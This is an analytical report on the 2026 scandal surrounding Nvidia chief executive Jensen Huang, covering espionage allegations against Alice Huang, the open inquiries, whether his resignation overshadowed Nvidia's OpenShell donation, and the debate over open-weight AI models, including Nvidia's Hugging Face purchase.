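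The claim that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence comes mainly from unnamed American officials. The Times reported that intelligence agencies had concluded she was a Chinese asset who passed information to Beijing. Officials gave congressional staff a more limited account in November. According to Newsweek, as cited by Inquisitr, they said an officer of the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency, had been in touch with her since spring 2025 or earlier, but they had no evidence the ministry had told her to begin her relationship with Jensen Huang. By Jensen Huang's account, the relationship had already begun by spring 2025. The officials' account is therefore at least as consistent with the ministry approaching her because she knew him as with a planned operation.

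CIA director John Ratcliffe said publicly on 5 December that his agency had identified national security concerns in the case and passed the matter to domestic law enforcement, but he did not say that Alice Huang was a spy. When an interviewer asked about her links to the ministry, Ratcliffe replied that Chinese law requires any Chinese national to share information with the state (Stanciuc, 2026, *Alice Huang under DOJ foreign-agent investigation, CBS reports*). Such a requirement would be a reason for caution with any Chinese business partner, but it isn't evidence about what Alice Huang did. China's foreign ministry calls the allegations "baseless".

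Nvidia's board found no reason to believe that anyone had compromised company secrets or national security. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 6 December that prosecutors had no evidence to charge Huang or anyone else at the company, and he warned against assuming that Alice Huang is a spy.

These conclusions deserve less weight than they might seem to. The board relied on the government's judgement about security, so its conclusion is not independent of the government's. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that by Huang's own testimony federal investigators had not questioned anybody at Nvidia. If that is right, prosecutors had not yet looked in one of the most obvious places for evidence. Trump also had a personal stake, because a finding that Huang was a security risk would raise the question of why Trump had not acted sooner. ABC News' *Timeline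 of the stunning fall of powerful Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) cites sources who said that officials had briefed the president on the suspected link in autumn 2025 and again in May 2026.

Singapore is the only government known to have completed an inquiry into Alice Huang. The inquiry concerned suspected false declarations about server purchases, not espionage. The authorities found insufficient evidence that she was involved in the declarations, but concluded that she had knowingly misrepresented her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a warning and banned her from returning.

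It has not been proven that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence or obtained any Nvidia secrets, or that Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China. Jensen Huang told the senators that he believes smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said he had not believed Megaspeed was involved. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its do-not-sell list in June 2025. The Times reported that Megaspeed still received advanced Nvidia chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars over the following months, which Nvidia will have to explain whether or not anyone was spying.

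### Inquiries still open in December

At least seven inquiries, some overlapping, were open in early December. The newest, which CBS News' *DOJ investigating Alice Huang for potential foreign agent violations, sources say* (2026) revealed on 6 December, concerns Alice Huang herself and involves two laws. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who act for foreign interests in the United States to register, and a section of the criminal code forbids acting there as a foreign government's agent without notifying the authorities. To convict her under either law, prosecutors would have to show that she acted on China's behalf, so contact with a Chinese official would not be enough.

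On the day Huang resigned, the senior Democrats on two congressional committees opened the first inquiry into the Trump administration's part in the affair, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*.

| Who is investigating | Subject | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| FBI and Justice Department | Whether Alice Huang acted as an undeclared foreign agent | No charges by 7 December |
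| Justice Department, after Commerce | Whether Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China | No public charges |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Whether Nvidia misled investors | Civil inquiry, according to The Wall Street Journal |
| Nvidia | Huang's conduct | Still open on 23 November; Huang has promised to cooperate |
| House committees | Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed and the administration's role | Interviewed Huang on 1 December and Nvidia's general counsel on 2 December |
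| Senate Banking Committee | Chip smuggling and national security | Questioned Huang on 3 December |
| Senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees | The administration's dealings with Nvidia | Opened on 12 November |

Tangermann's headline names Nvidia as the target of the FBI's new investigation, but the article describes an investigation of Alice Huang. The mistake is easy to make because the older export inquiry could still involve Nvidia as the supplier of the chips.

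Democrats also want to know whether Nvidia tried to influence that older inquiry. The Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Commerce Department's investigators in August 2025 and said that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior official there, had given permission. The department told Mollman that Kessler had not authorised the contact in advance. One of these accounts must be wrong or incomplete, and interviewing Kessler under oath would probably help settle which.

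Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to answer questions in Congress on 17 December, and the Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear. The Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Meeks, who is in line to chair the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calls the questioning so far "only the beginning". Senator Elizabeth Warren, who will chair the Banking Committee, has indicated that she thinks Huang lied in his testimony and that she would consider referring him to the Justice Department.

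### Amanda Brock's argument

The claim that Huang's resignation buried the OpenShell announcement comes largely from Amanda Brock, chief executive of OpenUK, an organisation that promotes open-source technology in Britain. She told Kelly, for an ITPro article, that "Jensen's exit this week" had overshadowed the donation, which "should have been big news".

The statement combines a judgement about what deserves attention with a claim about cause. The judgement is defensible, because companies are giving AI agents access to their files and passwords, and Nvidia, the best-known company in the AI industry, had just given up sole control of software for restraining those agents. Someone who follows open source for a living could reasonably think the donation mattered more over ten years than who ran the company that week.

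But news editors tend to choose stories by what has changed that day, and on 10 November not much changed for anyone outside the project. OpenShell was already free to use, and CNCF admitted it only at the entry level, along with several other projects. The donation will look important if OpenShell becomes as widespread as Kubernetes, but editors in November had no way of knowing whether it would.

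Brock's claim about cause needs a closer look at the dates.

| Date in 2026 | The scandal | Open-source news |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October | The New York Times reports on Alice Huang | |
| 5 November | | CNCF announces that it has accepted Agent Substrate |
| 6 November | The Financial Times reports on the relationship | |
| 8 November | Nvidia's board announces an inquiry | |
| 9 November | Trump says the FBI is "looking into" a related matter | KubeCon opens |
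| 10 November | | Nvidia donates OpenShell |
| 11 November | The Times reports a second relationship | |
| 12 November | Huang resigns | KubeCon ends |
| 13 November | | ITPro reports that the controversy overshadowed the donation |

The donation came 12 days into the scandal and two days before Huang resigned. His resignation therefore can't explain any lack of coverage on 10 or 11 November, when reporters were most likely to write about the announcement. It could only have displaced later articles, such as analysis and interviews. Earlier reports of the scandal better explain any lack of coverage on those two days, because journalists who covered Nvidia were already busy with the board's inquiry and the spying allegations. Brock would have had a stronger case blaming the scandal as a whole, as ITPro did in its headline.

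Nvidia probably did not choose the date to hide the donation or to distract from the scandal. KubeCon's dates were fixed well in advance. CNCF's committee also considers applications only about every two months, so OpenShell's developers had probably applied before 29 October.

### Coverage in March and November

Nvidia also announced the donation of its GPU driver at a KubeCon in March, when Huang's position was secure. If the scandal kept OpenShell out of the news, the driver should have had wider coverage than OpenShell did.

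The known reports do not show such a difference. Help Net Security, a news site for security specialists, covered the driver. Sugue reported the OpenShell donation for IT Brief in November, and Kelly reported it for ITPro on 13 November. Vizard wrote about the opportunities for managed service providers, and Kerner wrote about NVKE and NVKR. All of these articles are for people who work with computer systems. On this evidence, the trade press gave November's package at least as much attention as the March donation, and neither became a story for the general public.

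The comparison is rough. A count of articles doesn't measure how many people read them, and a handful of reports is too few to reveal a moderate fall in coverage. The driver also interests mainly people who manage GPUs, whereas a newspaper could explain OpenShell to its readers as a way to stop AI agents from leaking passwords. OpenShell might have received more coverage than the driver in a quiet week, in which case it lost coverage even if the two received the same amount.

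Nvidia may also have drawn attention away from OpenShell by announcing so much at once. Kerner, for example, focused on the Kubernetes tools. A reporter with time for only one article about the package would have had to choose what to cover even if there had been no scandal.

Kelly's article appeared three days after the announcement, and its headline is about Huang. Without the scandal, ITPro might have published an ordinary report on 10 November or nothing at all. If it would have published nothing, OpenShell got an article because of the scandal, and probably one with more readers than a headline about a software foundation would attract.

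### How big events crowd out other news

Brock's explanation relies on a mechanism that economists have measured. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg examined about 5,000 natural disasters worldwide between 1968 and 2002 to find out whether television coverage affected the American government's decisions to send aid. A simple comparison would not have answered this, because worse disasters get both more coverage and more aid.

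Eisensee and Strömberg solved the problem by looking at what else was happening at the time. An evening news programme has a fixed length, so a big story leaves less time for everything else. They measured this "news pressure" by the number of minutes that programmes gave to their top three stories, and also looked at disasters that happened during the Olympic Games. Neither the Olympics nor other big stories make an earthquake less deadly, so any difference in coverage must come from competition for airtime.

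Disasters that struck when there was a lot of other news got less coverage, and the United States was less likely to send aid. To have the same chance of receiving aid, a disaster during the Olympics had to kill about three times as many people as one on an ordinary day. The effect was strongest for disasters of middling importance, because television covers catastrophes and ignores minor floods regardless of what else is in the news.

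Something similar could have happened to OpenShell. *Jensen out* (Fried, Mills and Curi, 2026), the Axios AI newsletter for 12 November, led with Huang's exit and called it a "corporate earthquake". The newsletter was 1,335 words long, so a long item on Huang left little space for others. Websites have no such limit, but their reporters have limited time, and those best qualified to write about an Nvidia donation were often the ones covering Huang.

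Unlike the Olympics, which have no connection with an earthquake, the Huang scandal involved the same company as the OpenShell announcement. It kept Nvidia reporters busy, but it also made editors more willing to run anything about the company, as ITPro's headline suggests. It is hard to know which effect was stronger.

A single case can't show whether the scandal buried the announcement. Eisensee and Strömberg could compare thousands of disasters in busy and quiet weeks, so the details of any one disaster mattered little. Nvidia donated OpenShell once, and nobody can observe how the press would have treated the same announcement without the scandal. The week would not have been quiet even without it, because the United States had held midterm elections on 3 November. A proper test would need many donations of similar software, some of which happened to coincide with big technology stories,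 and CNCF admits enough projects each year for somebody to attempt one.

The donation was probably too technical for general newspapers and television to cover in any week, like the minor flood in the disaster study. The scandal could have made a difference in the trade press, where OpenShell was important enough to cover but not so important that sites had to return to it. Some follow-up articles may well have gone unwritten. "Overshadowed" is fair, since far more people read about Huang than about OpenShell. Kelly's summary that the controversy had "essentially buried the story" is too strong, because several trade outlets reported the announcement.

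The lost coverage may not have hurt the project much. OpenShell needs engineers to test it, report bugs and contribute code, and many of them were at KubeCon or follow CNCF's announcements. Wider coverage would have been more useful for reaching senior managers, who decide whether a company's engineers can spend work time on an outside project.

### The "last action"

Brock also told Kelly that the donation was a "last action" in support of open source. That was a natural description on 13 November, when Huang had just left and the board was looking for a successor inside and outside the company. But Huang was chief executive again ten days later, so the donation was only the last such act of his first period in charge.

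## Nvidia's support for open models and the doubts after Huang's exit

Brock's remark about a "last action" reflected a wider worry in November about Nvidia's support for open AI, of which OpenShell was only a small part. In September, Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing open-weight models, for almost $13 billion. Huang had also spent part of the summer arguing in Washington against restrictions on such models. If Nvidia dropped OpenShell, Red Hat or SAP could continue work on the code. Replacing Nvidia as a funder of open-weight models would be harder, because training a leading model costs far more than maintaining OpenShell.

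### The open letter of July 2026

The dispute over open weights intensified in July, when the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3. It ranked third on an index of leading models, behind closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the hardware site TweakTown. Some officials in the Trump administration reportedly wanted to limit the use of open models, many of which come from China. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) adds that in 2025 the Commerce Department had considered blocking access to Chinese companies' models.

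On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and 22 other companies and organisations, including Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation, responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defended distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. For unlawful distillation, they wanted targeted legal remedies instead of a broad ban.

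Huang shared the letter in his first post on X, Lichtenberg (2026) reported for Fortune. Two days earlier, he had defended Americans' use of Chinese models in an interview with Axios (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, 2026). He argued that open models let more people try AI for the first time, and that many of them will still pay for the convenience and better performance of closed services. On 28 July he made the same argument in Washington, where he met Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models and China* (2026).

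Accounts differ on who was behind the letter. In his September blog post *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) describes himself as a coauthor, while the programmer Willison (2026) writes in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft "shepherded" it. Both could be true if Huang worked on the text and Microsoft organised the signatures.

By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which lists them all. The signatories include AMD and Intel, which compete with Nvidia in chips, so the letter didn't serve Nvidia's interests alone. But many signatories sell chips, cloud computing or software for running models, and would earn more if open models spread.

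### Arguments for and against releasing weights

The signatories' most practical argument is that open models give users more control. A hospital, for example, could download a model, train it further on its own records and run it on its own computers, so no patient data would leave the building. The supplier could not later change or withdraw the model. The hospital also would not have to pay for a frontier model to do simple tasks such as sorting appointment requests.

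Competition should also lower prices, because any company with enough GPUs can offer the same open model, but so far it has not lowered them much. In *Open-source AI without Jensen*, Lambert (2026) explains that companies offering open models compete little on price because computing power is scarce, partly because Anthropic and OpenAI buy so much of it. This admission is more convincing because Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, strongly supports open models.

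The signatories also argue that openness improves safety because outside researchers can examine a model and find its weaknesses. They compare this with open-source software, but the comparison only partly holds, because nobody can read weights as a programmer reads source code. Still, researchers who have the weights can, unlike ordinary customers, measure what happens inside the model as it produces an answer and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version.

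The main argument against releasing weights is that nobody can take them back. The signatories concede this and add that modified versions are hard to trace. The developer of a closed model can block a suspicious customer or withdraw a faulty version, but someone who has downloaded the weights can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Releasing an improved version doesn't solve the problem, because a criminal can keep using the old one.

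The two sides disagree most about whether attackers or defenders gain more. According to the letter, defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to simulate attacks and find flaws first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a post on Anthropic's website that attackers are at least as likely to gain more. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence against it would take years to put in place. The letter's argument is much stronger for software, where a company can sometimes fix a flaw within days of discovering it, than for a pandemic.

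Banning American companies from using Chinese models would do little about either danger because, as Amodei observes, the people most likely to misuse a model are not legitimate American businesses and could still download it. Testing models before release makes more sense, since no one can make the weights private again afterward. But testers can miss a dangerous ability, and further training can add one later. Amodei also accepts that the tests would work only if they were global, which would require China's cooperation. He thinks China might agree to limited measures against biological weapons because it would be in danger too.

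### The positions of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Google signed the letter over the weekend after its publication, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), although both companies offer mostly closed models. Days before, Axios had listed OpenAI and Anthropic among the American companies lobbying the government to shut out Chinese models. OpenAI's signature is hard to reconcile with lobbying for a ban, but it is compatible with a narrower complaint that Chinese companies copy OpenAI's models, because the letter leaves room for action against unlawful copying.

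Anthropic did not sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its closed models from competition. Amodei wrote in his post of 27 July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed with the letter that they increase competition, at least for some uses, and give customers more control.

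| Issue | Letter signed by Nvidia and OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on open weights | Against "premature restrictions" | Against a ban |
| Distillation | Legal remedies for unlawful cases | Crackdown on industrial-scale operations |
| Tests before release | Favours testing, with no call to make it compulsory | Compulsory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed |
| Chip exports to China | Not mentioned | No sales of powerful chips, and action against smuggling |
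| Effect of openness on safety | Probably positive | Uncertain, to be settled by testing |

Anthropic's position on chips threatens Nvidia much more directly than its position on open weights. Amodei argues that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and his first recommendation is to stop selling them to China. Nvidia would lose sales immediately under that policy, whereas compulsory testing would affect it only indirectly.

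Critics doubt that Anthropic's position is consistent. In June, the company switched off two of its models worldwide after an American export-control order, because it had no practical way to apply a nationality rule to a shared cloud service. The Next Web notes that Anthropic called the order disproportionate and argued that other companies' models had the same capability. By that reasoning, restricting open weights would also take a capability away only from people who obey the rules. The comparison is a fair argument against a ban, which Anthropic does not support, but a weaker one against tests that would apply to every company's models.

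The law firm Mishcon de Reya questions the complaint about distillation. It points out that AI companies have themselves faced lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books, so their objection to others using model outputs without permission needs more explanation. It also describes Anthropic's concern about China as a matter of American policy rather than safety, since Anthropic sells its models to the American government and for defence. Amodei would presumably answer that repression by an authoritarian state is itself one of the dangers of AI, as his post presents it.

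### Why the resignation raised doubts

Nvidia has a commercial reason to support open models, whoever runs the company. Some of its biggest customers, including Google and OpenAI, are developing their own chips. If thousands of companies and governments run open models, Nvidia has more customers and depends less on any one of them. This explanation comes from Le Fil IA's *Le départ de Jensen Huang jette un doute* (2026), an AI-written French summary of a TechCrunch report from the day of the resignation.

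Supporters of open models worried that Huang's successor would agree with this reasoning but spend less on the models. Huang had pushed for the Nemotron models and invested in Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, two American start-ups that work on open models. Lambert described open models as one of Huang's "founder-style bets." A founder can defend a project that may take ten years to pay off. Lambert expected much of the funding to disappear while Nvidia concentrated on delivering chips. Nobody knew how Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, would treat open models.

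Lambert was equally worried about losing political protection. Some politicians want to regulate AI more strictly, and Lambert thought one strong Chinese model or one serious hack might bring restrictions. Huang could argue against them with more influence than most supporters of open models. Patience, speaking of the company as a whole, described Huang as Nvidia's "main channel to Washington and Beijing", a role that would not pass easily to a finance chief.

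The Financial Times reported that Huang's exit could also strengthen OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Le Fil IA describes Huang as the main counterweight to those two companies, which it says want more restrictions. That description of OpenAI is misleading, because the company had signed the letter in July.

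Nvidia's record was mixed even under Huang. After buying the start-up LeptonAI in April 2025, Nvidia promised to release its core platform as open source by 2026 but then abandoned the plan, according to a SemiAnalysis report cited in Open Source For You's *Caffe Creator Quits NVIDIA Over Open Source Dispute*. Yangqing Jia, who created the AI software Caffe, left the company as a result. Nvidia's money had not produced a leading model either. In November, Lambert judged a small model from Thinking Machines to be the best Western open-weight model for some time, but still far behind the newest Kimi model.

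Huang's return on 23 November removed the most immediate worry, since the person who made these bets was in charge again. It eased the political worry less, because Huang now has to defend himself in Congress over chips that may have reached China. That makes him a less persuasive advocate for using Chinese models, and politicians who distrust him may also become more suspicious of their use.

### The Hugging Face purchase and the Poolside licence

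Hugging Face is to AI models roughly what GitHub is to source code. Huang reports that more than 18 million people use it to share over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. Nvidia is the largest contributor, with more than 500 models. It is buying the site for exactly $12,930,300,000, apparently as a joke, because 129303 is the hugging-face emoji's Unicode number. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, calculates that the price is about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, which would put the revenue at about $150 million. Nvidia must therefore be paying mainly for the site's position among developers, not its current income.

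Begeek's *Hugging Face au cœur des incertitudes autour de Nvidia* (2026) notes that the purchase raises concerns about competition. For instance, an owner that sells chips could make its own hardware the easiest choice for running a model without removing competitors' hardware. Huang announced that Hugging Face would stay open to all model builders and continue to support other companies' chips.

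Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a web page that tracks these commitments, lists four:

- Hugging Face stays an open platform.
- Anyone can upload and download the models and datasets they choose.
- The site continues to support other makers' chips.
- Nobody has to use Nvidia's computing power to build on the site or deploy models through it.

Nvidia included the first three promises in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Only Huang made the fourth, and a new chief executive could have dropped it without contradicting the filing, which helps explain why Huang's departure mattered to the site's users. Even the other three give Hugging Face's users less protection than OpenShell's users have, because CNCF's rules give the Linux Foundation control of OpenShell's name, while Nvidia will own Hugging Face outright and could change its policies later.

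The deal had not closed by mid-November, and Inside the Suits expects it to close in the first half of 2027. Huang's resignation did not cancel it, because the agreement is with Nvidia, not Huang. His return makes it less likely that Nvidia will try to back out.

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called Huang's departure a sad day, according to Begeek. He promised on X that his company would keep fighting for open source whatever happened. Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) reported the promise alongside the uncertainty about Nvidia's strategy. Delangue can keep that promise while Hugging Face is independent. Once the sale is complete, he will need Nvidia's support and Nvidia could replace him, so the promise is better evidence of what Hugging Face intends than of what Nvidia will do.

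Nvidia has also committed $6 billion to license technology from Poolside, a start-up that makes AI models for programming, according to Le Fil IA. The licence is non-exclusive, so Poolside can sell the same technology to others. Unlike the Hugging Face deal, it does not give Nvidia ownership of the company. Le Fil IA reports the commitment as of 12 November but gives no payment dates, so it is unclear how much Nvidia has paid. A licence doesn't oblige Nvidia to publish what it builds with the technology, so the benefit to open-source AI will depend on whether Nvidia releases the resulting models.

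### What Huang told Congress about open models

Huang returned to the subject on 1 December, soon after his reinstatement, when he gave two House committees a five-page statement before a private interview. In it, he answered questions about Alice Huang and argued against tighter controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). His central principle, quoted in *Jensen Huang Prepared Testimony For Congressional Hearing Today* (Alois, 2026), was that the United States benefits when the rest of the world builds its AI on American technology.

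According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Huang Calls for Support of Open-Source AI Models* (2026), Huang told the committees in the interview that researchers can use open models to study AI systems and their safety, start-ups can build businesses on them, and established companies can use them to reinvent themselves. In his Senate statement two days later, he called open models "important to America's freedom to innovate". He did not repeat the July letter's admission that nobody can take back model weights once they are released.

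In *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps*, a 2 December report for Tom's Hardware, Ahmed (2026) interpreted the House statement as an attempt to secure a future for open-weight AI and keep CUDA relevant. CUDA is Nvidia's software for writing programs that run on its GPUs. Programmers have used it for almost 20 years, and moving a CUDA program to another maker's chips usually requires adapting and retesting it. This gives customers a reason to keep buying Nvidia's chips even when a rival's are cheaper.

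Open models and CUDA support each other commercially. When someone uses a closed model over the internet, the model's developer chooses the chips, but someone who downloads an open model has to decide where to run it. Nvidia's GPUs are the obvious choice if the model's developers built and tested it with CUDA. TweakTown writes that Nvidia doesn't particularly care which model runs on its chips.

Huang's views on open models are also connected to his opposition to export controls. If the controls lead Chinese developers to build their models for Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's, and those models become popular abroad, their users may have a reason to buy Chinese chips too. If the developers use Nvidia's chips, every popular Chinese model helps Nvidia. This argument is plausible as a business forecast, but a national policy based on it would have a serious drawback, because the same chips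 would help Chinese developers catch up with American ones, which Anthropic wants to prevent.

Lawmakers should also hear from people who sell neither chips nor models, particularly about safety, because Huang has a financial interest in open models and Anthropic earns income from closed ones. Those interests don't make Huang's or Amodei's arguments wrong.

### The claim that Huang's enemies targeted him over open models

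Some supporters of open models believe that Huang's views on such models caused his fall. The most prominent is Eric Raymond, whose essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* helped popularize open-source software in the 1990s. Raymond contends that the campaign against Huang "wasn't about national security or chips smuggling at all", and that people who fear AI influenced it. Tyson (2026) reported this claim in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's open-weight AI push, not a sex scandal*, published by Tom's Hardware on 8 December. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, has also suggested that Huang became a target because he backed open models.

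Raymond gives a motive, describing AI that people run on their own computers as the "worst nightmare" of OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies stand to lose customers if free models become good enough. But many other people, including opponents of chip sales to China, had a reason to want Huang gone, and a motive doesn't show that anyone acted on it. Supporting the claim would require evidence that an AI company or its allies gave the story to reporters or pressed officials to do so. The newspapers attributed their reports to unnamed American officials and, for the second relationship, to Nvidia employees.

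The dates give this idea little support. The New York Times began its series three months after the July letter, but the official concerns behind the series were older. American investigators started looking into Megaspeed in 2024, and officials had reportedly briefed Trump on the suspicions about Alice Huang in autumn 2025. Raymond could answer that Nvidia had supported open models for years before the letter, and that somebody may have held back old information until the right moment.

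Lambert makes a version of this argument about timing, without blaming AI companies. According to Lambert, the affairs were already known, and their publication "right after the midterm political swing" brought Huang down. The Times started the series on 29 October, five days before the election, although the most damaging reports came afterwards. The reports could also have come in quick succession because, once a newspaper has published one story about a powerful person, others with something to tell are more likely to come forward and rival newspapers start looking.

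Raymond's claim that national security had nothing to do with the case is also hard to accept. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that senators from both parties questioned Huang about smuggled chips at the 3 December hearing on export controls. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said that "our national security was jeopardized". Elizabeth Warren said the main questions were about whether Huang had put the country's security at risk for profit, not about his affairs. The senators' concern about chips is documented, even if they are wrong about Huang. A chief executive's reported relationship with a direct subordinate would also have been a problem whatever his views on open models.

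The closest Anthropic has come to replying is Amodei's post of 27 July, which denies that the company wants to shield itself from competition by banning open models. Amodei wrote it more than three months before Huang resigned, so it doesn't address the claim that anyone plotted against Huang. OpenAI signed the July letter, which counts slightly against the theory, though signing a letter takes little effort. Both companies also rely on Nvidia's chips, so a crisis at Nvidia could have hurt them as well as helped them. The idea that an AI company was behind the reports remains speculation unless the newspapers' sources come forward or investigators identify them.
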